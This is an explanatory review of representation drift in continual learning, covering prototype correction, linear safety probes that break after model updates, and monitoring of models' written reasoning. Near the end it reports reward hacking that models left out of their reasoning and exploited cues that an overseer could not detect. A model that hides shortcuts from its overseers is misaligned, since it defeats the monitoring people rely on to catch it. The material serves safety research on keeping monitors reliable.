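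Some such link is expected mathematically, because with the last layer frozen, the average loss on a task can change by at most a constant times the drift on that task's own inputs. General drift gives no such limit unless the representations of the old tasks' inputs move like those of general inputs. The limit doesn't guarantee a high correlation, though, because the loss also depends on the direction of drift. Wu's main experiment used one order of tasks and one random seed, and the 18 combinations came from only six languages, so the exact value of 0.85 is less certain than the contrast with general drift.

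The percentages measure how much the vectors changed, not how much ability the model lost. With the shared adapter, the model solved 32 of 128 maths problems, down from 71 originally, even though its loss on the reference solutions had fallen. With merged adapters it solved 94, despite a general drift of 64%. Much of the difference arose because the scoring program couldn't read the final answer in 96 of the shared-adapter model's responses, compared with 33 of the merged-adapter model's.

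### What the memory table costs

If an update changes none of the rows that a text uses, the model processes that text exactly as before at every layer. General maths and code rarely use the rows that an inflection task changes, which is why they drifted so little. But the inflection tasks shared rows with one another, including those for the formatting around every example, and later tasks overwrote these shared rows.

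The table was also worse at learning. Just after training on Northern Sami, the model got 13 of 64 test words right with the table and 31 or 32 with adapters. For Navajo it got 6 with the table and 23 with either kind of adapter. With the table, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 7.3 percentage points on average, close to the 7.0 for merged adapters, but accuracy on the hardest languages had started too low to fall much.

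Wu concludes that a model which keeps learning should write new knowledge only into the table, because drift that grows with each update will eventually ruin the model's general abilities. Interference between tasks then becomes a problem of managing the table. This is reasonable if the original abilities matter most. But the developers of the message assistant may care just as much about what it has learned since deployment, and in this experiment merged adapters learned and retained more.

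A follow-up paper, *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), left the original table untouched and stored new material in a removable patch. A small network, trained in advance, computed the additions without a backward pass through the model. Average task drift fell from 39% to about 18%, and accuracy on earlier tasks then changed by at most about half a percentage point. However, the model had learned very little that it could forget, since its net gain over 448 test items was −12.

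The patch made drift easier to trace. General drift, averaged over maths and code, was 33%, up from 21%. Most of it entered through eight rows that every example had changed, all for formatting text. Setting the patch to zero in those rows removed over 98% of the drift on maths inputs at the second layer, but also removed an improvement in loss on the same inputs.

### Stored prototypes that go stale

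This problem is easier to see in image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. After each stage, the system stores a prototype for every new class, which is the average of the vectors for that class's images. It classifies an image by computing the image's vector and picking the class with the nearest prototype. In the strictest setting, the system can't keep any old images, perhaps because of privacy or memory limits.

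When the next stage updates the encoder, new photographs of an old class get vectors in a different place, but the old prototype stays put. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) calls this prototype drift. Without the old images, the system can't compute the correct new average. The errors also lean one way: as *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains, predictions become biased towards the most recently trained classes, whose prototypes are up to date. (A safety monitor trained on a model's old vectors can go stale in the same way.)

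Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, proposed estimating how far each old prototype should move from the movement of current examples near it. The system still has the current examples, so it can run them through the encoder before and after the update. Let z_i be the old vector of current example i, δ_i its movement, and μ the stored prototype. The estimated movement of the prototype is a weighted average:

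Δ = Σw_iδ_i / Σw_i, with w_i = exp(−‖z_i − μ‖² / 2σ²)

The weight w_i is close to 1 for an example near the prototype and falls towards 0 with distance. The setting σ determines how quickly it falls.

Suppose the message assistant works this way with two-dimensional vectors. Its prototype for insults is at (2, 2), the developers have deleted the old messages, and σ is 1. They now train it on scams, three of which move as follows:

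| Old position | Movement | Distance from prototype | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.607 |
| (2, 4) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.135 |
| (6, 2) | (−3, 0) | 4 | 0.0003 |

The weighted average is about (0.82, 0.18), so the corrected prototype is at (2.82, 2.18). The third scam moved furthest but barely affects the average because it started so far away.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, learned in six stages. A network fine-tuned at each stage reached 37.4% accuracy, and correcting the prototypes raised this to 49.3%. Freezing the encoder after the first stage gave 50.3%, so the correction recovered much of the accuracy lost to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still did slightly worse than freezing. Yu and colleagues beat the frozen encoder, with 56.4%, when they also penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes.

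### From local shifts to learned maps

The weighted average assumes that a class moves roughly as the examples around it do. This assumption fails if the update stretches or rotates the space, even by a very simple rule. Suppose the scam update doubles every coordinate, so that the true average for insults moves from (2, 2) to (4, 4). The three scams then move by (3, 2), (2, 4) and (6, 2), and their weighted average puts the corrected prototype at (4.82, 4.36) instead of (4, 4).

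*Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) learns the rule instead, by running the current images through the old and new encoders and fitting a map that predicts each new vector from the old one. It then applies the map to the old prototypes. In the scam example, a linear map fitted to the three points would recover the doubling and put the prototype at exactly (4, 4). Fitting the map requires only the images and both encoders, not labels.

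They tested the learned map on encoders trained from scratch with a small first stage, which makes drift larger. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the final accuracy after ten stages was 40.5% without correction, 40.6% with the 2020 method and 45.4% with the learned map. On a 100-class subset of the larger ImageNet, the accuracies were 44.0%, 42.6% and 51.4%. The map worked about as well as keeping 20 old images per class. A plain linear map scored slightly higher than a small neural network, though the difference on CIFAR-100 was within the variation between runs.

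A class also has a covariance, which describes how widely its vectors spread in each direction. Some methods from 2025 correct the covariance as well as the mean. If a linear map A moves the vectors, their covariance changes from Σ to AΣAᵀ, so doubling every coordinate multiplies the covariance by four. A classifier that uses covariances would misjudge distances if it combined new means with old covariances. In *Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) both estimate the shift and rebuild the classifier, because they treat bias in the classifier's decisions as a separate problem from the movement of the vectors.

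Two estimators from 2026 address differences between classes. *Dual-Estimator* combines one map for the whole space with several local maps. Xu, Jin and colleagues show why this may help with an example in which Chihuahuas are the old class. When half of the new training data showed similar animals, such as terriers and Labradors, a single learned map placed the old prototype well. When only a tenth showed similar animals and the rest showed mostly vehicles, the map put Chihuahuas too far from Alsatians. Across 11 orderings of the CIFAR-100 classes, average final accuracy was 41.2% without correction, 40.9% with the 2020 method, 46.4% with the 2024 map, 46.8% with the 2025 method by He and colleagues, and 47.8% with the combined maps.

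The other estimator, which Xu, Jin and colleagues describe in *Class-Aware Drift Compensation for Non-Uniform Semantic Shift in Continual Learning*, uses a single map but applies more of the correction to classes that seem to have drifted further. These are its final accuracies on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Correction | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 37.2% | 18.3% |
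| Weighted average (2020) | 65.2% | 47.6% | 22.4% |
| Learned map (2024) | 67.4% | 55.3% | 42.9% |
| Map with class weights (2026) | 68.2% | 57.1% | 45.3% |

Correction matters more with more stages, but its errors also build up, because each stage corrects prototypes that earlier stages already corrected. On CIFAR-100 with 20 stages, the weighted average scored 32.0%, worse than the 34.8% with no correction.

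The best reported results come from limiting drift as well as correcting it. In *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Continual Learning with Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrected drift by fitting linear and slightly nonlinear maps, and limited it by training each new version of the model to imitate the previous one (distillation). On every dataset they tried, accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on all the classes together. Their encoders had already been trained on a large image collection, which is an easier starting point than an untrained encoder.

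### Hidden or lost

A map from old vectors to new ones can't restore a distinction that the encoder no longer makes. If the updated assistant gives sarcastic and sincere messages identical vectors, moving the prototypes won't separate the messages again. How much this correction can help therefore depends on whether forgetting has destroyed information or only made it harder to use.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues checked this by recomputing the old prototypes from all the old images with the new encoder. This method can't fix the problem once the old images are gone, but it can diagnose it. The recomputed prototypes recovered a major part of the accuracy that the stale ones had lost, so the encoder could still tell the old classes apart reasonably well.

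In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) studied features, which are smaller units than classes. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into many features of which only a few are active at once, to list the features an image model used for an earlier task. After the model had trained on another task, many of those features appeared to be gone, but a large share reappeared when the researchers fitted a linear map from the new vectors back to the old ones. With one distillation method, almost none were still missing after a second task of 20 classes. For most methods, recovery weakened somewhat as more tasks followed.

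They call a feature "lost" only if the map doesn't restore it and a classifier trained on the new vectors never correctly detects it. By this demanding standard, a feature that the classifier detects only occasionally still counts as decodable. Their map also needed images from the old task, so it shows what remains in the representation but offers no way to recover it once those images are gone.

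*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) measures the two kinds of failure separately. In one setting, accuracy fell by 0.26 with the original classifier but by only 0.12 with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the representation. In another, accuracy fell by 0.21 with the original classifier and by almost zero with a probe. The features in that setting had grown larger, so the original classifier, which was set for smaller values, made more errors.

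Probes can make forgetting look milder than it is. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) discusses a warning by van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe doesn't by itself prove that meaningful knowledge of the task remains. A probe learns from labeled examples, so it may relearn the task from general features that would have been useful anyway. *Accessibility Collapse* adds other evidence, including how much performance returns after experimenters reset and retrain the classifier, but this retraining also requires labels from the old task.

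In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by testing how the model itself uses the old information. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions (six, for example), then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the other half. But when an abandoned expansion appeared in their input, they still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and predicted the next token correctly. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

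The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The time until the models stopped producing the old expansions was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the rate would double the first duration and quadruple the second. One would expect the square if the slow decay comes from random noise that accumulates over many updates. A penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the slow decay. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between fast and slow forgetting in a bilingual model they fine-tuned on one language.

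*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) also distinguishes a loss of access to all old facts at once from a slower erosion of each fact. In some of its settings, further fine-tuning on the new facts brought the old ones back without rehearsal. A sharp fall in the message assistant's accuracy on insults may therefore be partly temporary, and the complete reset that some drift detectors trigger would discard an encoder that still holds most of what the assistant needs. But the slow erosion can continue while the assistant's outputs look stable, so accurate verdicts today don't guarantee that the distinctions behind them will survive another year of updates.

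### Whether the concept should have moved

Even a perfect map only shows where the old class would be in the new space, not whether its definition is still right. The usual benchmarks don't test this, because each stage contains only new classes, and the definitions of earlier classes never change. Experimenters score the final model against the original labels, so preserving the old meaning is always correct there.

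*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) describes cases where some of what a model has learned becomes wrong. In ecological monitoring, biologists sometimes split one category into several species or merge categories that they used to keep apart. A method that protects what the model learned earlier then preserves the errors too. Rehearsal had the same problem in the digit experiment when the rule changed.

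Suppose the assistant's old class of insults was half sincere and half sarcastic. The sincere ones averaged (1, 3) and the sarcastic ones (3, 1), so the prototype was at (2, 2). An update then doubles every coordinate, and a perfect correction moves the prototype to (4, 4). If reviewers have meanwhile decided that only sincere insults are harmful, the prototype should be at (2, 6). The developers can't work this out from the old prototype and the two encoders. They need new labels and the knowledge that the old class had two parts, which a single average doesn't record.

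Correction can also hide a change in the learned concept. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the assistant represent mild insults more like friendly teasing, and that current messages near the insult prototype move in that direction. Both the weighted average and the learned map would move the prototype with them, just as they would if the update had only rearranged the space without changing what the assistant treats as an insult. Neither method uses labels to estimate the movement, so a successful correction is not evidence that the concept stayed the same or that it should have.

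Developers can use a revised classification of bird species to decide which old classes to keep and which to replace. They may have no agreed revision to follow for a value concept such as harm, or for the values a language model expresses after fine-tuning. They can still measure how far the representation moved and correct a stale prototype, but they need another basis for deciding whether to preserve the old concept.

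## What happens to frozen monitors when the model underneath changes

When an update changes a model's representation, programs that only monitor the model can also make errors. A drift detector, for example, may compare the model's current vectors with older ones. A frozen monitor, which is a classifier trained on one version's vectors and then left unchanged, may check the current vectors for signs of a harmful request.

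### A distribution test on a moving encoder

When labels are scarce, researchers who study data streams often test whether new inputs come from the same distribution as older ones. A two-sample test does this by measuring how much two samples differ and raising an alarm if a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes two such tests.

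The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses one number per message, such as a classifier's score. At each possible value, it compares the share of old messages at or below that value with the share of new ones, and the KS statistic is the largest gap. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors, using a similarity k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance:

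MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for random variation. Leong randomly splits a set of reference vectors into two groups 1,000 times to find out how large MMD² can get by chance.

Leong freezes the reference sample before monitoring begins, which makes sense for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. But suppose the developers of the message assistant store the vectors of 200 January messages and compare them with those of 200 June messages. In January, one coordinate followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Updates since then have added 2 to that coordinate for every message, while senders kept writing the same kinds of message. About 84% of the January values are below 1, compared with 16% of the June values, so the KS statistic is about 0.68, well above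 the 0.14 needed for significance at the 5% level with samples of this size. For this coordinate, MMD² with σ = 1 rises from 0 to about 0.56. Both tests raise an alarm, although only the encoder changed.

If the developers kept the raw messages, they can fix this by running January's messages through June's encoder. That adds 2 to January's values as well, and the gap shrinks to what chance would produce. The reference messages should stay out of the training data, because a network may represent messages it trained on differently from new ones.

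Developers can't tell from stored vectors alone whether the encoder or the messages changed. Values centred on 0 in January and on 2 in June could come from a new encoder that adds 2, or from the same encoder and different messages. The stored numbers are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. If privacy rules force the developers to delete old messages, they can keep January's encoder, run June's messages through it, and compare the results with the stored January vectors.

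Even when the encoder is fixed, an alarm shows only that the inputs differ. In Leong's benchmark, the reference prompts were benign and the shifted ones were mostly harmful, so the mix of classes changed along with the wording. Leong therefore describes the results as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the encoder hasn't changed, because distribution tests don't measure which message has which vector, and a frozen monitor depends on that. If an update reversed the sign of the coordinate for every message, the bell curve would be unchanged and neither test would raise an alarm, but a classifier that relied on that coordinate would reverse its verdicts.

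### Linear probes after routine updates

Many frozen monitors are linear probes. A probe computes a score w · x + b from the model's vector x, where the weights w and the offset b come from labeled examples, and flags the message if the score is above a threshold. This takes far less compute than running a second model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then changed the models. Each probe was meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained five versions of each probe at six depths in each model.

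Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven were fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Three used adapters alongside the model, three merged those same adapters into its weights, and one used an adapter trained on a quantized model. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells.

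Duan measured each probe's AUC on the same test prompts before and after each update. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe unusable if its AUC was below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
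| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Separate adapters | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapters | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

This pattern makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve the original model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging the adapters made almost no difference, so the damage came from the weight changes rather than from how the developers served the model.

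The probes also differed greatly from one another:

| Monitored concept | Median starting AUC | Large drops | Unusable | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

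These rates include the quantized models, where only 16 of 840 cells had a large drop. The rate after fine-tuning alone must therefore have been between 82% and 86% for personal information and at most 12% for requests to refuse. The privacy probes started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller drop could make them unusable, but that doesn't explain why they had so many large drops.

Duan suggests that a probe for personal information relies on fine details, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad distinction such as harm. One of the three adapters also trained the models to remove personal information, which probably altered the part of the representation that the probe used. But an adapter trained on refusals and safety did little damage to the refusal probe, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the monitor for it.

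The percentages are shares of cells, not estimates of how often monitors fail in use. Many cells differ only in depth or the sample of training examples, and they cover only two models. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning held in both models and at every cut-off Duan tried for a large drop, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Realigning a probe without labels

A stale probe may still work if the new vectors are mapped back to the old space. Suppose a probe for the message assistant flags any message whose vector has a positive first coordinate. An insult has the vector (2, 1), so the probe flags it. An update then rotates every vector by 90°, so the insult moves to (−1, 2) and the probe misses it. The developers run a few hundred unlabeled messages through both versions of the assistant and fit a linear map from the new vectors to the old ones. The map sends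 (a, b) to (b, −a), which returns the insult to (2, 1), and the old probe flags it again.

This works like correcting a prototype with a learned map, except that the map runs from new to old and the system applies it to every incoming vector. It requires either the old model or raw messages stored with their old vectors, but no labeling. Like a corrected prototype, a realigned probe still applies the old standard even if reviewers have since changed theirs.

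Duan tested this repair on 216 cells, and the map repaired all 111 that had degraded enough to need it. The criterion was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if the map recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Actual recovery was much better. For personal information, AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from its original 0.855, and the map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of vectors made the probes worse, as did random rotations.

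In a separate check on 42 cells, Duan retrained the probes with labels, and the median cell recovered 98% of its lost performance. The label-free repair is stronger evidence that the old information survived, because the map uses no labels and the probe's weights stay fixed, so neither can relearn the task.

A linear map fitted without labels can transfer a probe even between separately trained models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral text to fit such maps between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. If that probe had an AUC of 0.90, the transferred one would have an AUC between 0.82 and 0.86. A map between a model and its fine-tuned descendant should work at least as well.

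### A large rotation with little loss

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found probes that kept working without repair after the model changed. Tsatsos trained them on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model, distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

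The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. In each model, Tsatsos also computed the safety direction, which runs from the average vector of the safe prompts to that of the unsafe ones, and measured how far it had rotated.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: AUC change |
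|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The angle did not predict the change in AUC. On OR-Bench, whose prompts were not used to train the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The intervals on XSTest are wide enough to allow a loss of a few hundredths, so the results show that accuracy was similar but not necessarily identical.

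A 30° rotation can leave a frozen probe's AUC only slightly lower. Suppose harmless and harmful messages form two round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 2 apart along the first coordinate. A probe that reads only this coordinate has an AUC of Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an update rotates the line between the centres by 30°, the gap along the first coordinate shrinks to 2 × cos 30° ≈ 1.73, and the AUC falls to 0.89.

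The loss can also be zero. Suppose the update leaves the gap of 2 along the first coordinate and adds a gap of 1.15 along the second. The line between the centres has again turned by 30°, but the old probe ignores the second coordinate, so its scores don't change. A new probe could do better by using both coordinates, reaching an AUC of about 0.95. Tsatsos's successor models resemble this case, since probes trained on them scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had on the base models.

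In both examples the old probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation a new probe could achieve. On the distilled models, the angles predicted 82–86%, but the old probes kept 88–98%. One possible reason is that real clouds aren't round. As Sadeghi and Becker explain, the direction that best separates two classes is generally not the line between their averages, because a good probe gives less weight to directions in which messages of the same class vary widely. If the averages move apart in such a direction, the angle grows but a new probe gains little. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory, and it did not appear consistently in the instruction-tuned models.

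### Why the two studies differ

Duan and Tsatsos overlap on one dataset, XSTest. Duan's refusal probe, like Tsatsos's, learned to separate its safe and unsafe prompts. That probe was the most stable of Duan's four, with a median AUC change of −0.005, so the two studies agree fairly well about the distinction they both monitored. Tsatsos did not test personal information, the concept whose probe failed most often in Duan's study, so Tsatsos's result gives little reason to trust a frozen privacy probe.

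The type of update matters too, but more training doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Tsatsos's probes survived distillation on 800,000 examples, which is a heavier change than a small adapter. Tsatsos also examined some models trained by reinforcement learning, but their vectors had barely moved, so those models couldn't be used to test whether a probe survives change. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, found that probes trained at one point in a model's training could predict the model's success on tasks at later points. Their best probe was a small network that read several layers and had an average AUC of 0.79, against 0.58 for a linear probe.

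Some of the difference comes from how the experimenters chose depths. Tsatsos used the depth at which the training prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan gave equal weight to six fixed depths and found that failures clustered at particular combinations of depth and concept.

AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose harmless messages have an average score of −1 and harmful ones +1, with a standard deviation of 1 each, and the probe flags anything above 0. It catches 84% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order of the messages stays the same, and so does the AUC, but the probe now wrongly flags half of the harmless messages.

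Tsatsos found that, at their default threshold, the original probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and 38–68% of them when run on the distilled models. A threshold can also work poorly on a new dataset even when the model stays the same. One that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

A modest fall in AUC can also hide a larger loss among the highest scores, where monitors often operate. The AUC of Duan's harmfulness probe fell by a median of only 0.024, but the probe's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. The developers of the message assistant would therefore need to check the threshold as well as the ranking after each update.

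Duan recommends rechecking every probe after any fine-tuning and tried to predict which probes most need it. The predictions used only facts available beforehand, such as the type of update, the depth and how widely the probe separated the classes. For types of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to check first, but not to justify skipping the check.

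### Simulated drift of "1 degree"

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from a language model's vectors, then simulated a model update by adding random noise to the vectors. Noise of size 0.02, which they describe as about 1° of drift, reduced AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. Leong cites the study as evidence that small drift can ruin a safety classifier.

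However, the drift turned each vector by about 31°, not 1°. Sahoo and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, and their formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the original vector, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about arctan 0.60. A typical coordinate is only about 0.033, so the noise is more than half as large as the values it changes. The figure of 1° would be right if the whole noise vector had length 0.02. At a setting of 0.01, below which they saw little damage, the angle is about 17°.

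They also tried adding one fixed vector to every message's vector. Here a setting of 0.02 does mean about 1°. But this shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the messages stay in almost the same order and the AUC should hardly change. Yet they report a collapse for this drift too, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

The simulation can differ from real updates even when the angles are similar. In an early run by Tsatsos, distillation moved individual prompts' vectors by average angles of roughly 16° to 38°, a range that includes the simulation's 31°, but the distilled models' probes kept working. Fine-tuning applies the same new weights to every message, so the vectors of similar messages tend to move together, and a map may be able to undo the movement. Independent noise moves each message's vector in its own direction, and no map can undo that because the vectors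 no longer contain the necessary information.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that the size of drift in production models is unknown. They also report that an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters was harder to monitor than a base model with 0.6 billion, but the cause could have been model size.

The study still shows that a classifier can stay confident as its accuracy falls. When accuracy had fallen to 52%, average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8. A linear classifier's confidence depends on how far a vector is from the boundary, and a vector can be far away on the wrong side. Developers who watch only average confidence could miss a broken monitor, so they need some labeled examples to test it.

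### When the monitor reads the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this text a boon for safety researchers, who can read it for signs of trouble, but questions how faithfully it reflects the way the model reached its answer. A person or second model that reads the reasoning is in much the same position as a frozen probe, because both the person and the second model rely on the usual meanings of words, and further training can change how the model being read uses them.

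In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They measured language drift as the divergence between the text humans would produce and what the model produces, counting both reasoning and answer. They proved that this training sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Fine-tuning on fixed examples does set a limit, because the model must keep giving those examples reasonable probability.

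Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance at the frontier. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose humans answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 on the answer alone, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a divergence of 1.06. The divergence grows without limit as the model becomes more reliable, even if its reasoning stays in plain English. Sullivan and Koller accept that all the drift can occur in the answers, but reply that if humanlike but mistaken reasoning led to correct answers, its meaning would have changed. That is plausible for problems people can't solve, but it is a separate argument from the proof.

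Sullivan and Koller measured readability more directly. They trained three small models on school maths problems, either by reinforcement learning or on worked examples. Three other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the first model's answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, whose base model could already solve many of the problems. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. This fits all three cases, but three models and one dataset can't rule out other explanations.

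They then had models from separate reinforcement-learning runs, all starting from the same model, read one another's solutions. For both Llama and Gemma, these models understood one another less well than models trained on worked examples did, so the runs had apparently drifted in different ways. An overseer who learned to read the reasoning from one run might not be able to read the reasoning from another.

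Unfamiliar language can still carry information. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. In such cases, an overseer might recover some of the information by learning how the model now uses words, much as a linear map repairs a probe.

Training can also remove the signal from the text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high reward instead of doing the task properly, in a small run that was not part of any production model. Training in this run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The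 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed "thought visibility", discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

An overseer who counted mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning would have seen a large apparent improvement while shortcuts became more common. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to the total, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (0.364 × 1.26 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 4.1). Learning the model's new vocabulary would not help to find these, because the reasoning doesn't mention them at all. An overseer who also checked the solutions could still have found evidence of them there.

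Developers can also train a model to keep such a signal in its reasoning. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, reports testing this with prompts containing cues to wrong answers that would earn a high reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of the model's responses exploited a cue in a way the overseer could not detect. When the researchers taught the model to mention the influence of such cues before reinforcement learning, the figure was 6%.

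## Telling apart a changed learner, a changed judge and a changed world

How to fix a rise in error depends on whether the messages, the assistant or the reviewers' standard changed. Developers can look for the cause by holding fixed an old copy of the model, a set of labeled examples, or the rule that assigns the predictions.

### Two versions of the model on two sets of data

Splitting a rise in error into a world term and a learner term requires a stored snapshot and labeled messages from both dates. Suppose the developers run January's assistant and June's on both months' messages and get these error rates:

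| | January's messages | June's messages |
|---|---|---|
| January's assistant | 10% | 12% |
| June's assistant | 17% | 18% |

Error in use rose by 8 points, from 10% to 18%. January's assistant does 2 points worse on June's messages than on January's, so the world term is 2. On June's messages, June's assistant does 6 points worse than January's, so the learner term is 6. The developers could also make the comparisons in the other order. The update adds 7 points of error on January's messages, so the learner term is 7. Switching June's assistant from January's messages to June's adds 1 point, so the world term is 1. Both splits add up to 8, and neither is more correct.

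They differ because of an interaction, which here is (18 − 17) − (12 − 10) = −1. The total rise of 8 is 2 from the change in the world, measured with the old assistant, plus 7 from the change in the learner, measured on the old messages, minus 1 from the interaction.

A change in the mix of messages could produce these figures. Suppose 5% of June's messages contain coded insults, which nobody used in January, and the rest are like January's. January's assistant gets half of the coded insults wrong and 10% of everything else, so its error is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10% = 12%. June's assistant has trained on some coded insults and gets only 37% of them wrong, but the same updates have raised its error on everything else to 17%, so its total error is 0.05 × 37% + 0.95 × 17% = 18%. The learner term of 6 points therefore combines a loss on familiar messages with a small gain on new ones. The developers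 could average the two orders, which gives 1.5 points for the world and 6.5 for the learner, but they would learn more by measuring the error on each kind of message separately.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. Developers deciding whether to bring back January's assistant need to know how it performs on June's messages, where it would do 6 points better than the current one. For measuring forgetting, the 7-point difference on January's messages is more relevant.

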